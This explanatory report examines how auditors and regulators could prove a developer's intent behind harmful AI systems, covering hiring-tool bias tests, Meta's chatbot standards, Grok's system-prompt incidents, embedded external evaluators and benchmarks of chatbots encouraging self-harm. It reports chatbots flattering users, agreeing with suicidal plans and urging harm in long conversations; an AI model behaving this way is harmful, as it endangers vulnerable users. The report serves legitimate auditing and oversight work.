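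In one common kind of training, people or another AI model score a model's answers according to written grading instructions, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that score well. The instructions are therefore close to a statement of what the developer wants. For the companion chatbot that learned to agree with a suicidal user, they might be the best evidence available. An instruction to reward replies that keep people talking would support the company's claim that it wanted longer conversations, while an instruction to reward agreement with plans for self-harm would discredit it.

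Training data is usually weaker evidence, because companies collect most of it in bulk. It is stronger evidence when somebody had to choose what to include or remove. If the company in version A deleted the records of older people whom recruiters had hired, that would be hard to explain as an accident. Training data can also help researchers find an objective that a developer has hidden in a model.

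Marketing ranks low for the hiring tool because a company that sells age discrimination has good reason not to advertise it. It would rank near the top for an undressing website, since customers have to be able to find the product. The table also doesn't show marketing's legal importance in the EU, where promotional material is part of what defines a system's intended purpose.

Published behaviour specifications, in which developers describe how they want their models to act, seldom contain anything incriminating. They are mainly useful for comparison with the rules a company gives its staff, and an investigator should ask why if the two differ.

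### Meta's internal chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what behavior staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them. The acceptable behavior included engaging a child in conversations that are "romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

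Meta confirmed the document was authentic. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The document makes it very hard for Meta to argue, as the developer in version C could, that nobody had thought about such conversations. Someone had considered an example and classified it as acceptable, and several departments had signed off on the standards. Meta's explanation that the passages were an error would be more convincing if one person had written them without review.

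But permitting an answer is different from trying to produce it. Meta noted in the standards that the answers they allowed were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. On the evidence Reuters published, this looks more like version B than version A. To show a purpose, an investigator would need more evidence, such as grading instructions that rewarded romantic replies to children, or a message about how much longer teenagers stayed when the chatbot flirted.

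Even that evidence might not fit a Texas prohibition, because the act's clause on sexual text conversations applies when the system imitates a child, and here the child was the user. The same document would probably count for more under the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people, where foreseeability matters, because a company that writes rules for a situation has foreseen it.

### The "Uyghur alarm"

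A test report can reveal a purpose by what the testers count as a pass. In December 2020 The Washington Post reported on a 2018 test report that IPVM, a video surveillance research group, had found on Huawei's website. Huawei had tested facial recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company, on its own video equipment. One of the functions tested, which the document recorded as passed, was a "Uyghur alarm" that would go off when the system recognised a member of the mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers.

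A bias test of the hiring tool might also find that the software can separate one group from everyone else, and the tester in version B reported this as a problem. The Huawei document instead listed an alarm for one ethnic group among the required functions, which shows that recognising the group was deliberate.

It is less clear whose purpose the document shows. Huawei said this was only a test, the function had never been used in the real world and the company supplied general-purpose products. Megvii said it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups. Either company might have been preparing for a customer's request, perhaps from a police force. The test report alone is not enough to determine that, but an investigator could look for the customer's specification, the message that added the alarm to the list and any later sales.

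Huawei's claim that no one had used the function would matter in Texas, where the attorney general cannot collect a civil penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. The claim is weaker evidence about purpose, because a company can want a function it has not yet sold.

### Two explanations for Grok

xAI, the company that developed the chatbot Grok, has explained two embarrassing episodes by describing changes to the chatbot's instructions. On 14 May 2025 Grok began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt early that morning without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts and to review changes more strictly.

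On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to code that supplied instructions to the chatbot on X. The instructions told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and told it to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said this had led the chatbot to repeat extremist views from users' posts.

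By xAI's account, someone deliberately wrote an instruction to produce the political content in the May episode. It is unclear whether the company intended this, and xAI did not publicly name the person responsible. The change history should identify the account that made the edit, and internal messages might show whether a superior had asked for it. Under the federal rule against intentionally encoding partisan judgments, such an instruction would be strong evidence if the company had adopted it, and much weaker evidence if one employee had evaded the company's controls.

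The July instructions were also deliberate, but they called for bluntness and imitation, not praise of Hitler. If xAI's account is complete, the result resembles version C. An investigator would want to know whether anyone tested the update before release and what staff did during those 16 hours. If staff saw the first posts and left the instructions in place because attention was good for business, the case would be closer to version B or even version A.

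xAI's decision to publish its prompts makes future changes easier to notice. But outsiders still depend on the company to publish every instruction that the chatbot receives, and a published prompt does not include the conversation that led to it.

### Why the records may be thin

None of these three disclosures is known to have resulted from an official demand. A news agency obtained one document, a company left another on its website, and xAI published its own explanations. A more careful company might have left much less evidence.

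The Texas act does not require companies to keep records. Driscoll advises them to keep records anyway, organised around the categories that the attorney general can request, and warns that a company with no documentation has no defence. The advice is sensible for honest companies, but the warning overstates the danger for dishonest ones, because the state has to prove intent and a lack of records helps the defendant. The law punishes people who destroy documents to evade a demand, but it does not punish a manager for answering a tester in person instead of in writing.

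A law that depends on intent can make this worse. An employee who writes "this tool rejects older people" has created evidence against the company, even if the aim was to get the tool fixed. The defence for violations that a company discovers through testing offers some reassurance, but a cautious lawyer may still tell staff to keep such findings out of email.

A company can also use attorney-client privilege to keep records from investigators. If its lawyers commission the age test in order to give legal advice, the company may be able to withhold their correspondence about the results. It cannot withhold the underlying facts, so the state can still run its own test on the tool or ask whether the company knew. But the state may not get to see the discussion of what to do about the results, which would best distinguish tolerance from purpose.

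Authorities can also require companies to document their systems. Driscoll points to a September 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company. The settlement required the company to give customers documentation on its training data, intended purpose and known limitations. This documentation gives an investigator more to compare with the product, though the company still writes it.

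*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between auditors who test a system themselves and auditors who verify the evidence a company submits about its own testing. The framework is based on the second approach, partly because auditors who run their own tests may be poor judges of them, though the paper acknowledges that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Verifying submitted evidence is a reasonable way to check whether a company tested its hiring tool properly, but it is poorly suited to questions about purpose, because a company with a forbidden aim would choose which documents to submit.

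### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine far more than submitted paperwork. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

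METR was free to share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

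This arrangement works fairly well for warning the public, but it would work less well for accusing a company of unlawful intent, because the company and a court would both expect to examine the evidence.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering them access, depending on the assessment, to source code, training data, technical documentation and discussions with the staff responsible. These include many of the records an investigator of purpose would want. But Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*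 (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than that promise.

The terms differ between assessors:

| Assessor | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
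| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, internal tests and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, treats the right to explain its own limits as essential. One of those limits particularly affects evidence of purpose. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer at a company with such a rule told an evaluator that sales staff had asked for a discriminatory feature, the evaluator could publish the remark only if the company or a document confirmed it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to attest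 to something.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

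EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

These evaluators look for dangerous behaviour by models, but the case for letting them in also applies to looking for unlawful aims among managers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development, and that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model. A developer's purpose is an extreme example, since versions B and C of the hiring tool can be identical files.

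An attorney general can compel a company to hand over documents, which an invited evaluator cannot do. Under the Texas procedure, the company can mark a document as a trade secret but must still hand it over, and the state must give 15 days' notice before disclosing it. However, the attorney general's demand must describe the documents with "reasonable specificity", which is difficult for someone who has never been inside the company. An evaluator who has worked there for four months may know that the tester's warnings go to a particular chat channel, and that someone closed the request for a fix the day before the launch.

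## How would an audit test for intentional discrimination?

One job applicant may have uncovered a real version A by changing her date of birth. She applied to teach English online for iTutorGroup, three connected companies with students in China, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later, she sent an identical application with a more recent date of birth, and iTutorGroup offered her an interview. This account comes from the complaint in a federal lawsuit, as reported by HR Dive.

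The EEOC (2023), which enforces federal law on employment discrimination, alleged in its lawsuit that iTutorGroup had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 qualified applicants were rejected as a result. The company denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants. If it hires in the United States again, it must interview those applicants and may not ask for dates of birth. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

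The alleged cut-offs, 55 for women and 60 for men, are themselves evidence of intent, because a model trained on past hiring decisions would be unlikely to produce cut-offs at exactly those ages. China's retirement age at the time was also 55 for women in office jobs and 60 for men, so an investigator would want to know whether somebody had copied those numbers.

Few cases are this easy, because many employers don't ask for a date of birth and many tools give scores that fall gradually with age. In these cases an auditor needs several tests, which the table lists roughly in order of how much they can show about a developer's reasons.

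| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rates | Decisions, and each applicant's age | One group does worse |
| Paired test | A way to submit applications | Age, or a sign of age, changes the result |
| Inspection | Code, settings and inputs | A written rule or an age field |
| Proxy analysis | Inputs, ages and a measure of job performance | An input is useful mainly because it tracks age |
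| Search for a fairer alternative | Sample data and some computing power | The developer could have avoided the disparity |
| Records | Internal documents | What the developer knew, and why it acted |

### Comparing outcome rates

The simplest test compares how often a tool passes people from different groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American rule of thumb, a group's pass rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of another group's.

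Suppose an auditor gets these figures for a tool that screens applicants for a technical job:

| | Under 55 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| With a recent software certificate | 280 of 700 pass (40%) | 16 of 40 pass (40%) |
| Without one | 15 of 300 pass (5%) | 8 of 160 pass (5%) |
| Everyone | 295 of 1,000 pass (29.5%) | 24 of 200 pass (12%) |

Overall, the older applicants' pass rate is only about 41% of the younger ones', so the tool fails the four-fifths rule badly. But age makes no difference among people with the certificate, or among people without it. Sargeant and Magnusson call equal overall rates "statistical parity" and equal rates among people with the same legitimate qualifications "conditional statistical parity". This tool has only the second kind. The auditor next needs to find out whether the work requires the certificate.

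Sargeant and Magnusson also criticise auditors who ignore uncertainty in their estimates. In this example, only 40 older applicants have the certificate. If the tool's true pass rate for such people were 40%, it would be unsurprising for anywhere from about 10 to 22 of them to pass, so an audit could easily miss a moderate bias against them.

An auditor also needs to know the applicants' ages. In a lawsuit against Workday, whose hiring software thousands of employers use, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged did not include it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). An auditor could estimate ages from graduation years, but would misjudge the age of anyone who studied late.

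Official audits can miss age discrimination. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) mentions a New York City law that requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules require auditors to compare pass rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age, so a tool that rejected everyone over 55 could pass the audit.

A disparity in outcomes can support a claim of disparate impact but not, on its own, a case under the Texas act.

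### A paired test with numbers

A paired test controls for differences in qualifications. The auditor writes an application, makes a copy that differs only in the applicant's age, submits both and compares the results. The iTutorGroup applicant did this once. One pair can be convincing when the software follows a fixed rule, but many tools give slightly different scores to the same application on different days, so an auditor testing them needs many pairs.

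With the hiring tool from the earlier examples, which rejects nearly everyone over 55, the answer would be obvious within a few dozen pairs. Suppose its bias is milder, and an auditor submits 400 pairs:

| | Older applicant passes | Older applicant fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Younger applicant passes** | 120 pairs | 60 pairs |
| **Younger applicant fails** | 20 pairs | 200 pairs |

The younger applicant passes in 180 pairs (45%) and the older one in 140 (35%). To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test, a standard method for matched pairs. The test uses only the 80 pairs in which the applicants get different results, because the other 320 don't show which age the tool favours. If age made no difference, the 80 pairs should split about evenly, but the younger applicant passes in 60 of them and the older one in 20.

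McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between the two numbers, divided by their sum:

(60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20

If age made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and would reach 20 or more roughly once in 100,000 tests. The auditor can therefore be confident that changing the applicant's age changed some of the results, usually in favor of the younger applicant.

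The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor made all 400 pairs by changing a few words in the same ten CVs, the evidence is much weaker than the statistic suggests. An auditor who tests 20 characteristics should also expect about one to pass the 5% threshold by chance.

The paired test still can't separate versions A, B and C, however many pairs the auditor adds, because a written rule that takes ten points off older applicants and a learned penalty of the same size would produce the same 60 and 20.

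### What should differ within a pair?

Age is hard to test because it affects so much of a CV. If the auditor changes only the date of birth, a tool that relies on graduation year will treat both applicants alike and appear fair. If the auditor changes the graduation year too, either change could explain a difference in the results. A careful auditor runs both tests, and a third that changes only the graduation year.

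Work history is harder to deal with. A typical 58-year-old has about 20 more years of experience than a typical 38-year-old. If the auditor gives both the same ten years, the older applicant has a long unexplained gap, and the tool may be reacting to the gap. If the older applicant gets 30 years, the two differ in experience as well as age. Neither design is clearly right, so both are worth trying, with the results reported separately.

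The auditor also has to choose which applications to test. Cen and colleagues point out that the number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million combinations. If a developer had written an age rule that applied only to sales jobs in one city, 400 pairs spread across the country might include hardly any of the affected applications.

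### Paired tests of language models in hiring

Researchers have run large paired tests on language models, mostly by changing the applicant's name to suggest a different sex or race. They disagree about which groups the models favour.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington reported in 2024 that models matching CVs to job descriptions favoured white-associated names in 85% of their comparisons and female-associated names in only 11%. In 2025 Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had several well-known chatbot models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men but marked down Black men. These differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

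Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, also in 2025, made their tests more realistic by adding details such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Short instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, failed in these.

The studies used different models and tasks, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that measure how similar two texts are, whereas the other researchers asked chatbots for a score or a decision. An auditor should therefore test the exact product an employer uses, with that employer's own instructions. From a finding that some language model favours women, an auditor can infer little about a particular hiring tool, and even less about age bias.

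### Looking for a rule or an age field

An auditor with access to the code can settle version A by searching for dates of birth, age limits and any step that changes a score after the model produces it. An auditor who examines only the model may miss a rule that the company keeps elsewhere, such as in a customer's settings.

Those settings can differ a lot. Bot Mutiny summarises Workday's description of three features in its software: one compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them, they were trained on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them. If so, an auditor who inspects one employer's version cannot assume that another employer's works the same way.

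An age field does not prove a discriminatory purpose, because a developer may keep applicants' ages to measure or correct bias. Sargeant and Magnusson note that deleting a protected characteristic can make a model less accurate. The auditor therefore has to work out how the tool uses the field. Storing ages only for a monthly fairness report counts in the developer's favour, while subtracting points for being over 55 is very strong evidence of intent to discriminate.

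American lawyers are unsure how far the explicit use of a protected characteristic proves intentional discrimination. Cen and colleagues write that courts generally treat cases about automated decisions as disparate impact, because it is hard to attribute intent to a model. But some people think any system that takes a protected characteristic as an input should face the stricter rules on disparate treatment. Others are considering applying those rules to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a model writes that an applicant "may retire soon" before giving a low score, the auditor knows age affected the result, but the sentence is weak evidence of the developer's intent, since a model could learn to write it from old recruitment notes.

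An inspection that finds no problems is not conclusive either. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as race, age or disability. A tool could fit that description and still reject older applicants because of their graduation dates.

### Is an input useful for anything except age?

In proxy analysis, the auditor checks whether an input such as graduation year helps predict who will be good at the job, or helps only because it reveals the applicant's age.

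Suppose the employer has performance ratings for several thousand past employees. The auditor trains a simple model to predict who got a good rating, and then adds inputs to see whether the predictions improve:

| Inputs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Skills and experience only | 70% |
| Plus graduation year | 73% |
| Plus age | 73% |
| Plus age and graduation year | 73% |
| Plus age and a recent certificate | 76% |

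Graduation year raises accuracy by three points when the model doesn't use age, and adds nothing when it does. The certificate adds three points even when the model uses age, so it has some predictive value of its own.

This result would undermine a developer's claim to have used graduation year as a measure of up-to-date skills. It would not show that anyone chose graduation year to exclude older people, because developers often give a model every field they have and let training determine which ones it uses.

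The ratings are the weak point of this method. If managers gave younger staff better ratings because they liked them more, age would appear to predict performance when it predicted only the managers' opinions. The employer also has no ratings for the people it rejected, so if it has hired only a handful of people over 55, it has very little evidence about how well older people do the job. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a similar problem in policing, where officers who stop more people from one ethnic group produce crime records in which that group is over-represented.

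Inputs can also be proxies for disability. In the Workday case, according to HR Dive, the applicants allege that the tools used breaks in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. They say these often correlate with conditions such as cancer and asthma. To test that claim, an auditor could check whether breaks in employment predict poor performance among people who took them for other reasons, such as raising children. If they do not, using them as an input would be hard to justify.

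### Could the developer have built a fairer tool?

A disparity is harder to excuse if the developer could have avoided it at little cost. Cen and colleagues explain how this matters under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination by race, sex, colour, religion and national origin. A disparate impact case has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that the tool disadvantages a protected group, usually with statistics.
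2. The employer shows that the tool serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need without undue hardship to the employer.

If the claimant cannot complete the last step, the employer wins. Suppose a tool predicts job performance correctly 80% of the time and passes men ten percentage points more often than women. An equally accurate alternative with a gap of three points would be strong evidence for the claimant, but one that closed the gap and was right only 60% of the time would not be.

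Finding the alternative can be very expensive. Cen and colleagues imagine a claimant who challenges a tool that screens written applications and video interviews. The claimant cannot afford to train a comparable model or collect enough data. The developer refuses to share its own data or model, calling them trade secrets, and the judge agrees. Many claimants would give up at this point, even if the developer could easily have built a fairer tool.

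The researchers propose showing that a fairer model exists without building it. For any level of fairness, there is a limit to how accurate a model of a given size can be. Plotting these limits gives a curve called a Pareto frontier. If the employer's model is on the curve, making it fairer would make it less accurate, but if it is far from the curve, the developer could have made it fairer without losing accuracy.

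Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how this curve changes as models and their training data get bigger. A claimant can train as few as seven small models, use them to fit the formula, and then estimate the curve for a model the size of the employer's. The method needs four things:

- test data, which both sides should already have from the earlier steps;
- a small sample of the training data;
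- an estimate of the size of the employer's model;
- an estimate of how much data the developer trained it on.

The employer or developer would have to supply the last three. A judge may be more willing to grant that request than one for the whole model, because it is much smaller.

The method is promising but not ready to decide a case. In tests on synthetic data, it still worked when some of its mathematical assumptions were false, but real job applications are messier. It also defines fairness as equal pass rates, which is one of several possible measures. A judge may find an estimated curve less persuasive than a working alternative, particularly if the employer's expert draws a different curve.

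It would also help less in a case about age. Under the federal age discrimination law, an employer can defend a disparity by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if the claimant finds a fairer method.

A fairer alternative can still be evidence of intent. The Supreme Court said in a 1975 case about employment tests that such an alternative would be evidence that the employer was using its own test as a pretext. The evidence is much stronger if the developer knew about the alternative. Developers usually train several candidate models and choose one, and they often keep the results. Suppose the logs in version B show two equally accurate candidates, one with half the age gap of the other, and the company released the one with the larger gap after reading the tester's report. The manager who made that choice would need to explain it. In version C, the logs could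 show the same two candidates even though no one had compared how they treated older people.

### What Mobley v. Workday has decided about intent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 on and got none of them. One job closely matched work he was already doing for that employer as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

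Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, July 2024) allowed his disparate impact claims to continue. She found it plausible that the software was responsible because he had received so many rejections from such varied employers and had alleged that its training data was biased. The rejection in the middle of the night suggested that no human had made the decision.

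She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, an employer's awareness of such effects is not enough to show intent. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Feeney*.

Lin dismissed the claims because Mobley had not alleged enough facts to suggest intentional discrimination, not because she found that Workday had no such intent. She said he could ask to restore them if Workday's documents revealed evidence of it. That is a sensible compromise, since an outsider can seldom know a company's reasons before seeing its files. But he must still find that evidence while litigating a different claim, in which the company's reasons matter less and lawyers may not look for them.

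Lin also decided that a software company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates part of its hiring to the software. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned in the order that without agent liability nobody would be liable, because the vendor that intended to discriminate would not be the one hiring.

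She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort its workers by date of birth and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Many AI products fall between these examples. A general-purpose chatbot resembles the spreadsheet when a recruiter uses it to alphabetize names, but it resembles Workday's tools, as alleged, when the recruiter asks it which ten people to interview.

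### Where the Workday case stands

On 16 May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group could include millions of people.

In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law protects only existing employees from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the law as Workday does, so an appeal could still end the age claim. Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

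More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse a separate request to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday's main arguments are that employers made all the decisions and that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored them.

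Workday also compares the applicants' statements about 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features with those about nearly 500 that had not. The applicants describe the same results from both groups, rejection or silence. Comparing employers with and without a feature is useful in an audit, but these statements are poor evidence for it. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their experiences would look similar whether or not the software was biased. A better test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants before and after employers switched a feature on partway through the period. This would require the age data that the expert did not have.

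Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. They concern whether the applicants can sue as a group, so she will not need to decide what Workday intended.

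## How would an audit test for incitement to self-harm, violence or crime?

An auditor can count who passes a hiring tool because it produces a score, but a chatbot can respond well to a message one day and badly the next. If an auditor finds a chatbot urging someone towards self-harm, that shows the system sometimes does this. To prove a breach of the Texas act, the state must also show that someone developed or deployed the system in a manner that "intentionally aims" at encouraging harm.

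An AI system may occasionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime for several reasons. A companion chatbot that learned to agree with everyone may encourage a suicidal user because agreement kept earlier users talking. A model trained on thrillers may keep speaking as a villain after the story ends. Or an employee may have written a system prompt telling the chatbot to urge users on, and only this cause clearly involves a forbidden aim. Tests can make some explanations less likely, but they seldom leave just one. They would be more useful under the EU's manipulation ban, which can apply because of a system's effect, even without a forbidden aim.

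### The American test for incitement

A company accused under the Texas clause will probably argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output. The US Supreme Court set the test for incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. A government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In 1973 the Court protected an antiwar protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because he was not calling for imminent action.

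Courts have not settled how this applies to a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. *Brandenburg* applies only if the output is speech, and a court would then have to decide whose intent counts, since the developer did not choose the sentence and probably never saw it. The Texas clause, like *Brandenburg*, requires an aim, but it does not require the harm to be imminent or likely.

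The *Brandenburg* test fits suicide less well, because suicide is not a crime in Texas and so is not obviously "lawless action". A California appeals court still applied the test in 1988, when parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, and ruled for Osbourne. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. That ruling does not bind Texas courts, but a developer would cite it to challenge the word "encourage" in the Texas act. The developer could also cite the act itself, which forbids any reading that adversely affects free speech.

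The state's best precedent may be a 1997 federal appeals case about a manual for contract killers. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar the victims' families from suing the publisher. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and an AI company is unlikely to make a similar concession.

An auditor should therefore record whether the reply was harmful, whether the user had described an immediate danger, whether the chatbot urged action now or at an unspecified later time, and how likely a person in the user's state was to follow the advice.

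### Four behaviours to count separately

Suppose a man is talking to a chatbot about his former boss. The chatbot could go wrong in four ways:

| Behaviour | Example | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to refuse | He asks for help damaging the boss's car, and the chatbot helps | Weak safeguards |
| Agreeing | He says he will damage the car tonight, and the chatbot calls that fair | Training that rewarded agreement |
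| Encouraging | He starts to have doubts, and the chatbot tells him not to back out | An instruction, a persona or a reward for intense conversations |
| Raising it unprompted | He only complains about the boss, and the chatbot suggests damaging the car | The same, or something in the training data |

Auditors can learn more about a system's design when the chatbot encourages harm or raises the idea itself than when it agrees or fails to refuse. If the user supplies the harmful idea and the chatbot goes along with it, the chatbot may just be too agreeable. But agreeableness cannot explain why a chatbot argues against a user's doubts about acting on it. If the chatbot raises the idea itself, the cause must lie in its training, its instructions or what it has stored about the user, most of which the developer controls.

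*BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a paper on automated audits, describes a scoring rule with a similar ranking. A model scores highest if it raises self-harm unprompted with a distressed user. It scores lower if the user explicitly asked for the information, which the paper regards as closer to a compliance failure.

Neither behaviour proves that the developer intended it. A user may have created a cruel character and forgotten to tell the investigators, or the model may have picked up the suggestion from a film script. But if a chatbot keeps raising self-harm with people who never mentioned it, its developer will find it hard to blame the users.

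### Running the conversations

A model's encouragement of harm tends to build up over a conversation, so auditors learn little from asking a single question. Instead, they have a second language model play the user over many turns and a third grade the replies.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as permission for a risky act. Each of the resulting 30 simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The simulated users could not directly ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so the test measured more than whether a chatbot refuses.

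The researchers also compared the grading model with 27 clinicians, who provided 488 ratings of individual exchanges. The correlation between a clinician's rating and the model's was 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was even lower, at 0.41. The model is therefore about as good a grader as another clinician, but a single score from either is unreliable. Two grading models from different companies correlated at 0.91 on a summary score for whole conversations, which suggests that grading is consistent across models, though both could make the same mistake. In an audit meant for court, people should read every conversation that the grader flags as encouragement, and a random sample of the rest.

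The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. This is a good way to find weak points, but the results do not show how often failures happen in ordinary use, and they are weak evidence of whether a chatbot suggests harm unprompted. To test that, an auditor needs simulated users who are sad or angry, never mention harm and do not steer the conversation.

Another method is to replay real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported that chatbots had drawn them into delusions. The tested model wrote its own reply to each user message, and then the conversation continued as it had in reality. The user messages are real, but they don't respond to the tested model's replies, so the test can't show whether the model would have calmed the user down or made things worse. The grading model agreed moderately with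 human annotators, scoring 0.566 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 found

Weilnhammer and colleagues rated chatbots on a ten-point scale of concerning behaviour, where 1 is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Scores got worse as conversations went on. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its later replies were also somewhat safer, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later. Companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest, but the rise in risk over a conversation matters for the design of any audit.

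Moore and colleagues give an even stronger reason to test long conversations. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised this to 41.1%. A chatbot could therefore pass a ten-exchange test and still fail to discourage self-harm in a user who has been talking to it for weeks. The rate at which chatbots facilitated harm ranged from zero for some versions of GPT-5.4 to 11.6% for a version of Grok 4.20.

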